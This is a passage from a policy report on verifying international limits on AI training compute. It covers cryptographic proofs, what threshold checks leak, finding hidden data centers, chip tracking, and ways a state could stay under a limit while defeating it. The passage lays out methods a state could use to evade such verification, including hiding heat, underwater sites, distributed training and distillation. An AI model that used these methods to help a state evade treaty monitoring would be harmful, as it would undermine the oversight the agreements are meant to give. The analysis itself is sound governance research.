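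The claimed overhead for the developer is 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of it comes from forcing the chips to give exactly the same result each time, which slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 percent, but only on eight H100s training a model with 7 billion weights. The overhead from hashing is partly an estimate. Developers of very large models also often split each multiplication among the chips in a server. With current software, getting the same result each time from this arrangement could add another 6 to 10 percent, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the real effect to be smaller. Single-digit overhead is a plausible goal, but nobody has run the whole system to confirm it.

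They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and that custom verification chips would take six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic. The initial target is a model with one million weights. The model in the cost estimate has about 400,000 times as many. If the initial attempt ran into a fundamental obstacle, the whole design would have to change. Chips also occasionally make random errors. A very large run might contain 100 to 1,000 of them, and a cheater could try to pass off deliberate changes as random errors.

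The design also covers only dense pre-training, the main training run of a model that uses all its weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after the main run, training that spans several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these without starting over, but developers already rely on them heavily. A proof about one declared run also gives no information about other chips at the site, so inspectors would still need to account for how those chips were used.

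A more immediate problem for a state that wants to hide its computing power is that the running total of FLOP is public. If a rival saw the total rise by about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, it could infer that the run was using around 16,000 H100s at 40 percent of top speed. A designer could try to fix this by committing to the running total and giving a range proof for it. But the record also shows how many steps the run takes and how many layers the model has, so the rival might still be able to estimate the run's size.

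### Devices that hold the data and release one answer

A sealed device could check a total with much less mathematics. The state would enter its figure for each site, the device would add the figures, and a light would show whether the sum was under the limit. Nuclear specialists call this arrangement an information barrier. It requires the state to trust that the device won't leak its figures and the inspectors to trust that nobody has rigged the result.

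*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) addresses the first of these worries by collecting less information. Inspectors would use a neutron beam to compare a warhead with a genuine one from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. A full neutron spectrum would contain so much data that nobody could easily prove it held no secrets, so the equipment would count neutrons only within agreed time windows and never record a spectrum. This also removes the digital equipment that both sides would otherwise have to authenticate. A device for chip totals could likewise accept one number per site and have no input for serial numbers, customers or locations.

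For training runs, the device has to handle code and data, which is harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, thinks confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips is usable today at limited scale for data of low sensitivity. It thinks a scalable system for extremely sensitive computations might take a few years of intense effort. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such hardware, so the parties would have to trust those companies' supply chains. Cankaya's proposed guarded room avoids this because each side supplies its own computers to repeat the work. He would replace the repeated work with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

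A state has little reason to trust a sealed device to check a simple total, since it can already prove with ordinary software that the total is under the limit. For checking a training run, guarded computers are closer to being usable than proofs are.

### How much a single answer reveals

Even a perfect proof must reveal whether the total is under the limit. Suppose a rival thinks that a state has between 100,000 and 10 million chips, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a stock below 1 million is as likely as one above it. Learning whether the stock is below 1 million gives the rival one bit of information, which is the answer to a question with two equally likely outcomes.

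The table shows how quickly a rival that could keep choosing new limits would narrow down the total of a state that has 2 million chips.

| Is the stock below this number? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | No | 1 million to 10 million |
| 3.16 million | Yes | 1 million to 3.16 million |
| 1.78 million | No | 1.78 million to 3.16 million |
| 2.37 million | Yes | 1.78 million to 2.37 million |
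| 2.05 million | Yes | 1.78 million to 2.05 million |
| 1.91 million | No | 1.91 million to 2.05 million |
| 1.98 million | No | 1.98 million to 2.05 million |

After seven answers, the top of the range of possible totals is about 4 percent above the bottom. The rival now knows roughly what the state's total is, even though the state never declared it and each proof was perfect.

No treaty would openly allow seven such questions, but negotiators could include several by accident. An agreement with a reporting threshold, a licensing threshold and a ban would show which of four bands the total falls in. Separate limits for regions or companies would reveal more. The parties should therefore count every threshold as a question and set all the thresholds in advance.

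Passing a check against a high limit reveals less than passing one against a low limit. With the same starting beliefs, the rival would already be 85 percent sure that the stock was below 5 million, so a passed check at that limit would add only about a quarter of a bit, compared with 2.7 bits at a limit of 200,000. The state would have revealed most of those 2.7 bits by agreeing to such a low limit and keeping to it.

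The timing of checks can also reveal the total. If a growing stock passes a check at 1 million in March and fails a check at the same number in April, the rival knows the total for that month almost exactly. A rival that could choose the dates might use a reporting threshold to find the day the stock crossed it. Fixed dates prevent this, but they also let a state move chips abroad just before each check. The state could instead commit to its total every day and prove once a quarter that all the daily totals were below the limit. The rival would then get only one result for the whole quarter, and the state could not pass by moving chips abroad for a single day.

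### Information from outside the proof

In practice, a rival will combine each answer with everything else it knows. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what AI verification can learn from arms control, argues that this could make even narrow compliance data valuable to a spy. Repeated reports on total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could compare these with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and equipment shipments. It could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what future systems might infer.

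The timing of a commitment can leak information even when its contents stay hidden. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that a rival could match new records in their warhead register to activity seen in satellite images. If a state updated a chip register after every delivery, the rival could count the deliveries. To prevent this, the state could publish the same number of commitments at the same time each day and fill the unused places with empty ones.

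Opening part of a record can also reveal information in records that remain closed. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia asks where an American warhead was during one event and what was done to it. The United States reveals that the warhead was undergoing maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, and also reveals the link to the previous record. Under the treaty's rules, a warhead can't change location without a transport record, so Russia now knows that the earlier event also took place at Pantex. More precise rules about permitted behavior let a rival deduce more from a few facts.

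Daley proposes that designers require monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that the parties can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they shouldn't see would not be enough. He wants a technical body to specify what each mechanism could reveal to a defined adversary, then test how much leaks when the adversary asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data. The agreement would also limit how long anyone could keep the collected data.

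There is little evidence so far on whether a real system could pass such tests. Daley refers to recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he does not name its authors or give its figures. He says the work does not show that a whole monitoring regime would be filterable against a hostile state, and he calls that possibility conjecture. He also accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that no safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

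Designers could measure how much a mechanism adds to what a rival already knows. If a rival estimates from satellite images and trade records that a state has between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips, a passed check at a limit of 1 million halves that range. The rival would learn nothing new about the total from a passed check at 2 million.

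## Finding data centers that were never declared

A state could prove that its declared total is under the limit, pass an inspection at every declared site, and still carry out a banned training run in a building it never reported. Inspections of declared sites are weak evidence that no site in the state's territory exceeds the limit, because the state chooses which sites to declare and would commit any violation at an undeclared one.

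*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, centers on this problem. It divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the agreement, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the enforcement breaking point, the FLOP limit (or similar figure) below which the available methods stop working.

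Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the limit is lowered, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. A lower limit lets a violator use a smaller building, which looks more like its neighbors. It does not make known chips harder to monitor, and as a last resort the authorities can cut the power to the building that houses them. New chips come from a few factories whatever the limit is. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nevertheless focus most on monitoring known chips. Their own analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

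### What outsiders know about the world's chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, publishes estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide from these estimates. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

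Epoch, which was looking only for large sites, had identified data centers holding about 15 percent of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. It could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. A state that gathered a million H100-equivalents at one site could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, the size at which the loosest published bans begin, in about a month at 40 percent of top speed.

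Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers who owns chips from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. This doesn't establish where the chips are or who uses them, because a company may keep its chips in another country or rent them to someone else. The estimates are also too coarse to reveal a missing site. Epoch's range for Google's own custom chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1 percent of the width of that range.

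Outsiders know much more about American AI computing power than about China's. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and they and their suppliers report to shareholders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes China's total as an unanswered question.

### How small a site satellites can recognize

Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The servers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but removing their heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such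 a small building is suspicious.

Smaller sites lose this distinguishing feature. The table gives the time each would need at 40 percent of top speed.

| Size of site | What shows from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 megawatts) | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 (1 megawatt) | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
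| 100 (0.1 megawatts) | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A lower limit also gives other states less time to notice a violation. Suppose that spies and informants together have a 50 percent chance per year of exposing a site just below the 10-megawatt floor. They would expose it before it finished a run of 10^26 FLOP about 42 percent of the time, but before it finished a run of 10^24 only 0.5 percent of the time. (Construction takes months, which adds to their chances in both cases.)

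The floor is based on a single analysis, which used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than open researchers.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch generally starts with a candidate from news, permits or an existing database, then uses satellite images to confirm it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure for this method, and that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. Searching satellite images also produces false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged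 one in a thousand of a country's 5 million commercial buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 5,000 sites.

As chips improve, the same floor will correspond to more computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska held 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At the 2028 density, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks.

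### When a state hides the building

The 10-megawatt floor applies only if nobody is trying to conceal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could perform 10^27 FLOP in 289 days. Every published ban discussed earlier starts at or below 10^27 FLOP, so satellites alone could not verify any of them against a government that was good at hiding data centers.

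Heat is the hardest sign of a data center to hide, so Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising. They also list ways to evade it, such as building underground, placing the data center inside a power plant, or pumping the heat into a large body of water. If a 10-megawatt site released all its heat into a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second, the water would warm by only about 0.02 degrees Celsius.

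A state might even put the chips underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether anyone could do this at the scale frontier training requires, and whether heat, sound or images would expose such a site. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated the question before.

Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from the compressors and fans of an underground data center. But the inspecting state has to place the sensors near the suspected building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. The operator can also dampen the vibrations. Intercepting a site's communications is no more reliable, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks.

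A great advantage of satellite monitoring for a secretive state is that the state does not have to hand over anything. Its rival will take the pictures with or without an agreement.

### Electricity records and informants

Electricity records might reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings do not. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's records, but many other sites have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock too. A 100-kilowatt load would not stand out among millions of commercial customers. A state could also generate the power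 on site, and then the utility would have no record of it.

These records would reveal far more about the inspected state than satellites do. To show that no customer was a hidden data center, the state would give its rival the electricity use of its factories and perhaps its military bases. It could instead run an agreed search program on the records and release only the addresses that the program flagged. The rival would then need a way to check that nobody had deleted a customer from the records beforehand.

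People can report things that instruments miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection and secure reporting channels for employees, contractors and local residents. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement. A treaty would need another source of money, since a government caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. The government could also stop its employees from reaching the channel. Small sites have fewer employees who could inform on them, and satellites are also less useful for finding them.

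An informant program does not require a state to declare its total computing power, but the state cannot control what an informant reveals. Someone who knows where a hidden cluster is may also know how the company running it trains its models. If both parties trusted a neutral office, it could receive the reports and pass on only the location of the suspected site.

### Visits to suspected sites

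An inspecting state that suspects a building needs a way to get inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site it suspects, whether declared or undeclared. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and the convention's executive council can block a frivolous or abusive request only by a three-quarters majority. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

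The host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

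An AI version could be simpler if the agreement limits the size of sites. An undeclared site above the limit is a violation whatever its chips compute, so inspectors would not have to read any code. They could check the power supply first. If a building could draw no more than 500 kilowatts, it could not run 10,000 H100s, and the inspectors could leave without entering the server room. If it could draw 10 megawatts, they would open randomly chosen racks to look for AI chips.

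About five days can pass between the notice of a challenge inspection and the inspectors' entry. That would be little time to move 1,250 eight-chip servers past people watching the exits, but plenty to erase the records of a training run. Challenge inspections therefore work much better for verifying a limit on sites than a limit on training runs.

Challenge inspections also depend on good leads. If inspectors had 5,000 suspicious buildings and could visit 20 a year, random visits would have a 0.4 percent chance each year of reaching a single hidden site. Each request also reveals to the host which building its rival suspects, and sometimes how the rival found out. As with queries to a sealed inventory, an agreement would need to cap the number of requests so that a rival could not use them to spy. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure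 is untested against a government that is hiding something.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because they expect secret data centers to be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Tracking also helps if a state spreads its chips over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be large and complex. If tracking worked perfectly, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

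Later, the chips could help show where they are. In one design Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. This might reveal only a chip's general location, which is less useful for choosing targets than an address. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

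Customs and financial records can help in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a program in which US officials check buyers of American military equipment before and after shipment. Wasil and colleagues expect cheaters to use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

American export controls show how many chips can evade oversight. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, or about 3 percent of the 20.2 million in the world. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000. Inspectors at the factories and in the receiving data centers should miss fewer chips, because export controls relied on sellers and middlemen to say truthfully where the chips were going.

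A register would also have to be accurate to within one chip in 2,000 for inspectors to notice that 10,000 were missing from a stock of 20.2 million. If 1 percent of the chips failed each year and their owners threw them away without a witness, about 200,000 would go missing each year for innocent reasons.

### How much a state could hide

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. It estimated how much computing power China could divert if it began a year before the agreement. According to a reader's quotation in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group is 80 percent confident that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its middle estimate is 1.5 million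 H100-equivalents. For that to fall within the range, the world stock would have to be above 100 million, at least five times Epoch's figure.

The estimate covers how much a state could set aside at the start, not the probability that others would later discover the project, which would reduce the threat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the proposal's text, restates the group's figure as the share of existing chips that the two states could locate, 98.5 percent. It adds that a government training a military AI on the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

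These figures assume a great deal of disclosure. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side could audit. The estimate also assumes the United States carries out its part competently. An agreement that relied on threshold checks alone would lack the tracing and joint control, so a state could presumably hide more. Even Epoch's lowest estimate for smuggling into China, 290,000, is 1.4 percent of the 20.2 million, which is the top of the group's range.

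Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. Epoch has located only 15 percent, but the two figures are compatible because a company can easily declare a site that outsiders have never identified. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

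Plan A can tolerate a hidden stock of this size because it aims to keep covert projects far behind the declared ones, which would have about a hundred times as much computing power. A fixed limit on training runs can tolerate much less hidden computing power, because a state with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 19 days.

### Keeping the register from becoming a full inventory

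Tracking chips from the factory is the most promising way to prevent hidden sites, but it produces most of the inventory that threshold checks were meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues accept this tradeoff. States that object to it have several alternatives, but each weakens the check.

An international body could hold the register and report only whether the numbers match, much as the IAEA holds states' nuclear declarations. The rival would not see the total unless someone leaked or stole it. But one theft would expose both countries' complete lists, so the body's computers would become a prime target for intelligence services. Each state would also have to accept the body's assurance that the other was complying, without seeing the evidence.

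The states could avoid relying on such a body by sealing the register with the cryptographic commitments already described. Chip factories could publish a commitment for every delivery, and each state could publish one for every site. Dividing the combined delivery commitments by the combined site commitments would give a commitment to the number of missing chips. A range proof could then show that this number was below 800, which would be enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year. A state that left out a large site could not produce the proof. For new chips, this would fix the main weakness of a sealed inventory. It would work only if the factories reported their true output, so each side would need inspectors at the other's plants or some equally reliable check. Nobody has tried this design, and chip makers would still know what they had sold.

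Tracking only new chips would spare both states from declaring the chips they already own. For a while, this would keep each state's total computing power fairly well hidden. But if the world's stock of chips later grew fivefold, tracked chips would make up at least 80 percent of it, and an unsealed register would reveal most of the total. The old chips would remain a risk until they wore out, even if they became a negligible share of the world's computing power.

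The remaining choice is to keep no register and set the limit high enough that a small hidden site does not matter. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a single site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to exceed it, and satellites would have a good chance of finding any much larger site that the state had not concealed. The parties would still have to accept the risk of a well-hidden site with 100,000 H100s, which could reach the limit in 289 days. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the site with 10,000 H100s would need only three days, and a state probably could not accept that risk without a register.

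## Staying under the limit while defeating its purpose

Even if the register worked and inspectors knew where every AI chip was, a state could keep each recorded training run below 10^25 FLOP and still end up with the kind of model the limit's drafters wanted to prevent. It could spread one project over many small sites, do much of the work in ways the count leaves out, or find better training methods. It could also collect enough chips to break the limit faster than anyone could respond. A treaty can outlaw some of this, but better methods and large stocks of chips are legal under a limit on training runs alone.

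### Spreading one project over many sites

In an ordinary training run, no step can finish until every chip has done its part, so one faulty chip can stall thousands of others. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, cites a run by Meta that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. The chips also exchange enormous amounts of data. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

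Developers have since found ways to exchange much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. The sites can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits, and save the rest for a later exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that combined these techniques and describes it as the largest collaborative run of its kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes. The chips were therefore computing 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent in an earlier internet run called INTELLECT-1.

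The table compares models trained over the internet with two trained in central clusters. The FLOP figures come from the formula based on weights and tokens. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

| Model | Where the chips were | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Spread over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
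| Consilience | Spread over the internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Spread over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Central cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Central cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the centrally trained models, although Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differed in data and training methods. Training it took about half of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in the strictest published ban, and about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP.

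Researchers disagree about how much quality a model loses when its training run uses many more sites. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) predicts that DiLoCo would often produce a better model than ordinary training on the same amount of data, with less than a hundredth of the communication. Epoch AI reads the same research less favorably, and estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Nobody has tested the method on anywhere near 10,000 sites, but if that trend continued, a run of that size would need six times as much computation as a central one to produce an equally good model.

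Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will match the largest companies this decade, mainly because volunteers can't gather enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. These internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall.

A government could use chips already in the country and lay fast cables between its sites, so it would not have to rely on volunteers. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over a slower network, at 1 gigabit per second. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own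 clusters from communities that train over the internet. A state evading a treaty could combine a company's central control with a community's small sites.

Robi Rahman's paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates training on sites too small to trigger monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of workshop papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports his main result that a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware at such sites. The cost would deter most companies, but many governments could afford it.

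INTELLECT-1 already shows part of the problem on a small scale. Each participating machine had eight H100s, half the number at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Together the machines passed 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for reporting a training run. They would count as one cluster under the draft because they worked on the same task, but inspectors would have had no reason to visit any of them.

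The new techniques also make slow links less effective at keeping small groups of chips, or pods, from training together, so a speed limit that works when the parties sign may be too loose a few years later. In the earlier example, a pod needed 63 years to send its corrections at 1 megabyte per second. With the settings that Lidin and colleagues chose, it would send less than 2 percent of the values, once every 30 steps, and would finish in about 11 days. Each pod must also receive the other pods' corrections, which would take about 200 days in a group of 20. The parties could slow incoming data further without revealing any secrets, but customers would then wait much longer to upload documents and images.

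Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting unregistered hardware and protecting whistleblowers. Tracking would help most, but catching small sites would mean tracking nearly every chip, which would require extensive disclosure.

Splitting a project among firms or countries creates what Daley calls an accounting and attribution problem. Inspectors might know about every run without knowing which ones belong to the same project. Rules for adding up runs help only if inspectors can tell that one run continued from the weights of another. An agreement could require developers to publish a hash of each run's starting and final weights. The starting hash would have to match an earlier run's final hash, or the starting weights would have to be generated from a public random number. A rival would learn which projects built on each other, but not how many chips they used. The rule wouldn't bind a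 company in a country outside the agreement.

### Work that the count leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Producing the attempts can take most of the computation. The INTELLECT-2 project coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing model. Epoch AI found that the machines producing attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the weights, so a treaty that counted only the updates would miss four-fifths of the total.

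Erben and colleagues would also count the attempts, but inspectors would first have to recognize them. A machine producing attempts runs a model and generates text, just as it would for a customer. It can also use weights that are two to five updates old, so it doesn't have to stay synchronized with the other machines. Slow links would hinder this work but not prevent it. A pod receiving 1 megabyte per second would need about 18 hours to download each new version of a model with 32 billion weights.

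Inspectors could detect hidden reinforcement learning if operators had to register a hash of every model they ran for customers. The inspectors would choose some answers at random and check in a guarded room whether the registered model reproduced them. Reinforcement learning keeps changing a model's weights, so the registered version would soon stop giving the same answers. The test requires exact reproduction, which, according to MIRI, Cankaya has shown is possible without slowing the system down, even if the inspectors use different hardware. The inspectors would need to know how the operator arranged its hardware and software. They would also have to process customers' questions and the model's weights in the guarded room, which many companies would resist even if only a pass or fail result left the room.

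That test would not detect distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. The stronger model doesn't change, so its answers would match its registered hash. Suppose a model with 400 billion weights writes 100 billion tokens of training text for a new model with 10 billion weights. Writing the text takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and training on it takes another 6 × 10^21. The total is less than 1 percent of a 10^25 FLOP limit, though the stronger model might have taken ten times the limit to train before the agreement began. It is hard to predict how much of the stronger model's ability the new model would acquire.

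A treaty could add the computing power used to train the stronger model to the new model's total. But text from strong models is common on the internet, so almost any new model might then exceed the limit. It would be more practical to control access to the strongest models and investigate customers who request unusually large amounts of text. Each model's owner could do this itself and give inspectors only a summary. A rival that wanted to check the summary would need the customer records, which might reveal government users.

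Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Daley points out that this can add new abilities without new training. If training runs were limited to 10^25 operations, a site with 100,000 H100s could use that much computation on answers every three days, and the training limit would not restrict it.

Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and the use of models. They think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one data center and monitoring that data center closely. They also suggest training models to refuse to help violate international agreements. In 2024, they thought a few years of work could probably make this feasible for the models of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more advanced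 ones.

A cap on a site's capacity restricts both training and answering, and inspectors can check it without reading anyone's questions. But it also limits permitted services, including harmless ones that need a lot of computing power.

### When better methods make the limit too high

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to produce an equally capable model. Heim and Koessler describe this as gradual progress, not circumvention. That distinction matters to a domestic regulator deciding whether to punish a company, but it would be less reassuring to a rival government, because a legal training run could still produce a dangerous model.

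To keep the same effect, a limit would have to fall by the same factor as the required computation. The rate of improvement is uncertain, so the table shows how a limit of 10^25 would have to change if methods became three or six times as efficient every year.

| Years after signing | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
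| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, limits that assume a threefold yearly rate and a sixfold yearly rate differ by a factor of four. Drafters who assumed threefold when the true rate was sixfold would permit runs four times too large, and drafters who made the opposite mistake would ban harmless work.

A falling limit also makes hidden sites more dangerous. If efficiency tripled every year, then two years after the parties signed, 88 H100s could do in a year what about 800 could at signing. If it grew sixfold every year, 22 could. Most methods for finding undeclared data centers would be useless against a site that small. The parties would need to track chips more closely just to keep the level of protection they had when they signed.

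Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in 2024, and cite research finding that computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Combined with that trend, two years of threefold annual efficiency gains would cut the cost of an equally capable model to about $400,000, and two years of sixfold gains would cut it to about $100,000. Inspectors might then have to watch more organizations.

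Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold over time. Models above it may turn out to be harmless, and falling costs bring more small organizations under the rules. Regulators could instead measure "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP total for better methods. It tracks risk more closely than raw FLOP but is much harder to measure. Rival states would have to agree on how good each other's methods were, and those methods are among developers' most closely guarded secrets.

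The parties could instead write a schedule of falling limits into the agreement at the start. Passing a check at each new limit would reveal a little more about a state's largest run, but the state would know in advance what it would be revealing. However, a fixed schedule can't respond to an unexpected discovery. A joint committee could change the limit when necessary, but it would need evidence about recent progress, and a state that had made a secret advance would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

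Another option is to restrict research into better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher examines more than 20 ways to check such restrictions, according to MIRI. They include international search warrants, ordinary intelligence work and reviews of developers' training code. He favors automated code reviews that call in a person only when necessary, and he considers whistleblower protection easy to introduce because it requires no new technology. Inspectors would learn less about a state's chips than they would when checking a compute limit, but they or their software would have to examine the ideas that give its companies an advantage.

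Another MIRI researcher, Peter Barnett, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could wait too long to act, because restrictions that would work now may become unworkable as chips spread and methods improve. He recommends tracking new and existing chips before any agreement requires it. This would keep such restrictions possible, but it would also start the inventory that many states want to avoid.

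### Chips held ready for a breakout

A limit on training runs doesn't restrict how many chips a state owns. A state could obey the limit for years while expanding its data centers, then withdraw from the agreement and start a much larger run. Arms control specialists call this a breakout. How dangerous it is depends on whether other states have time to respond.

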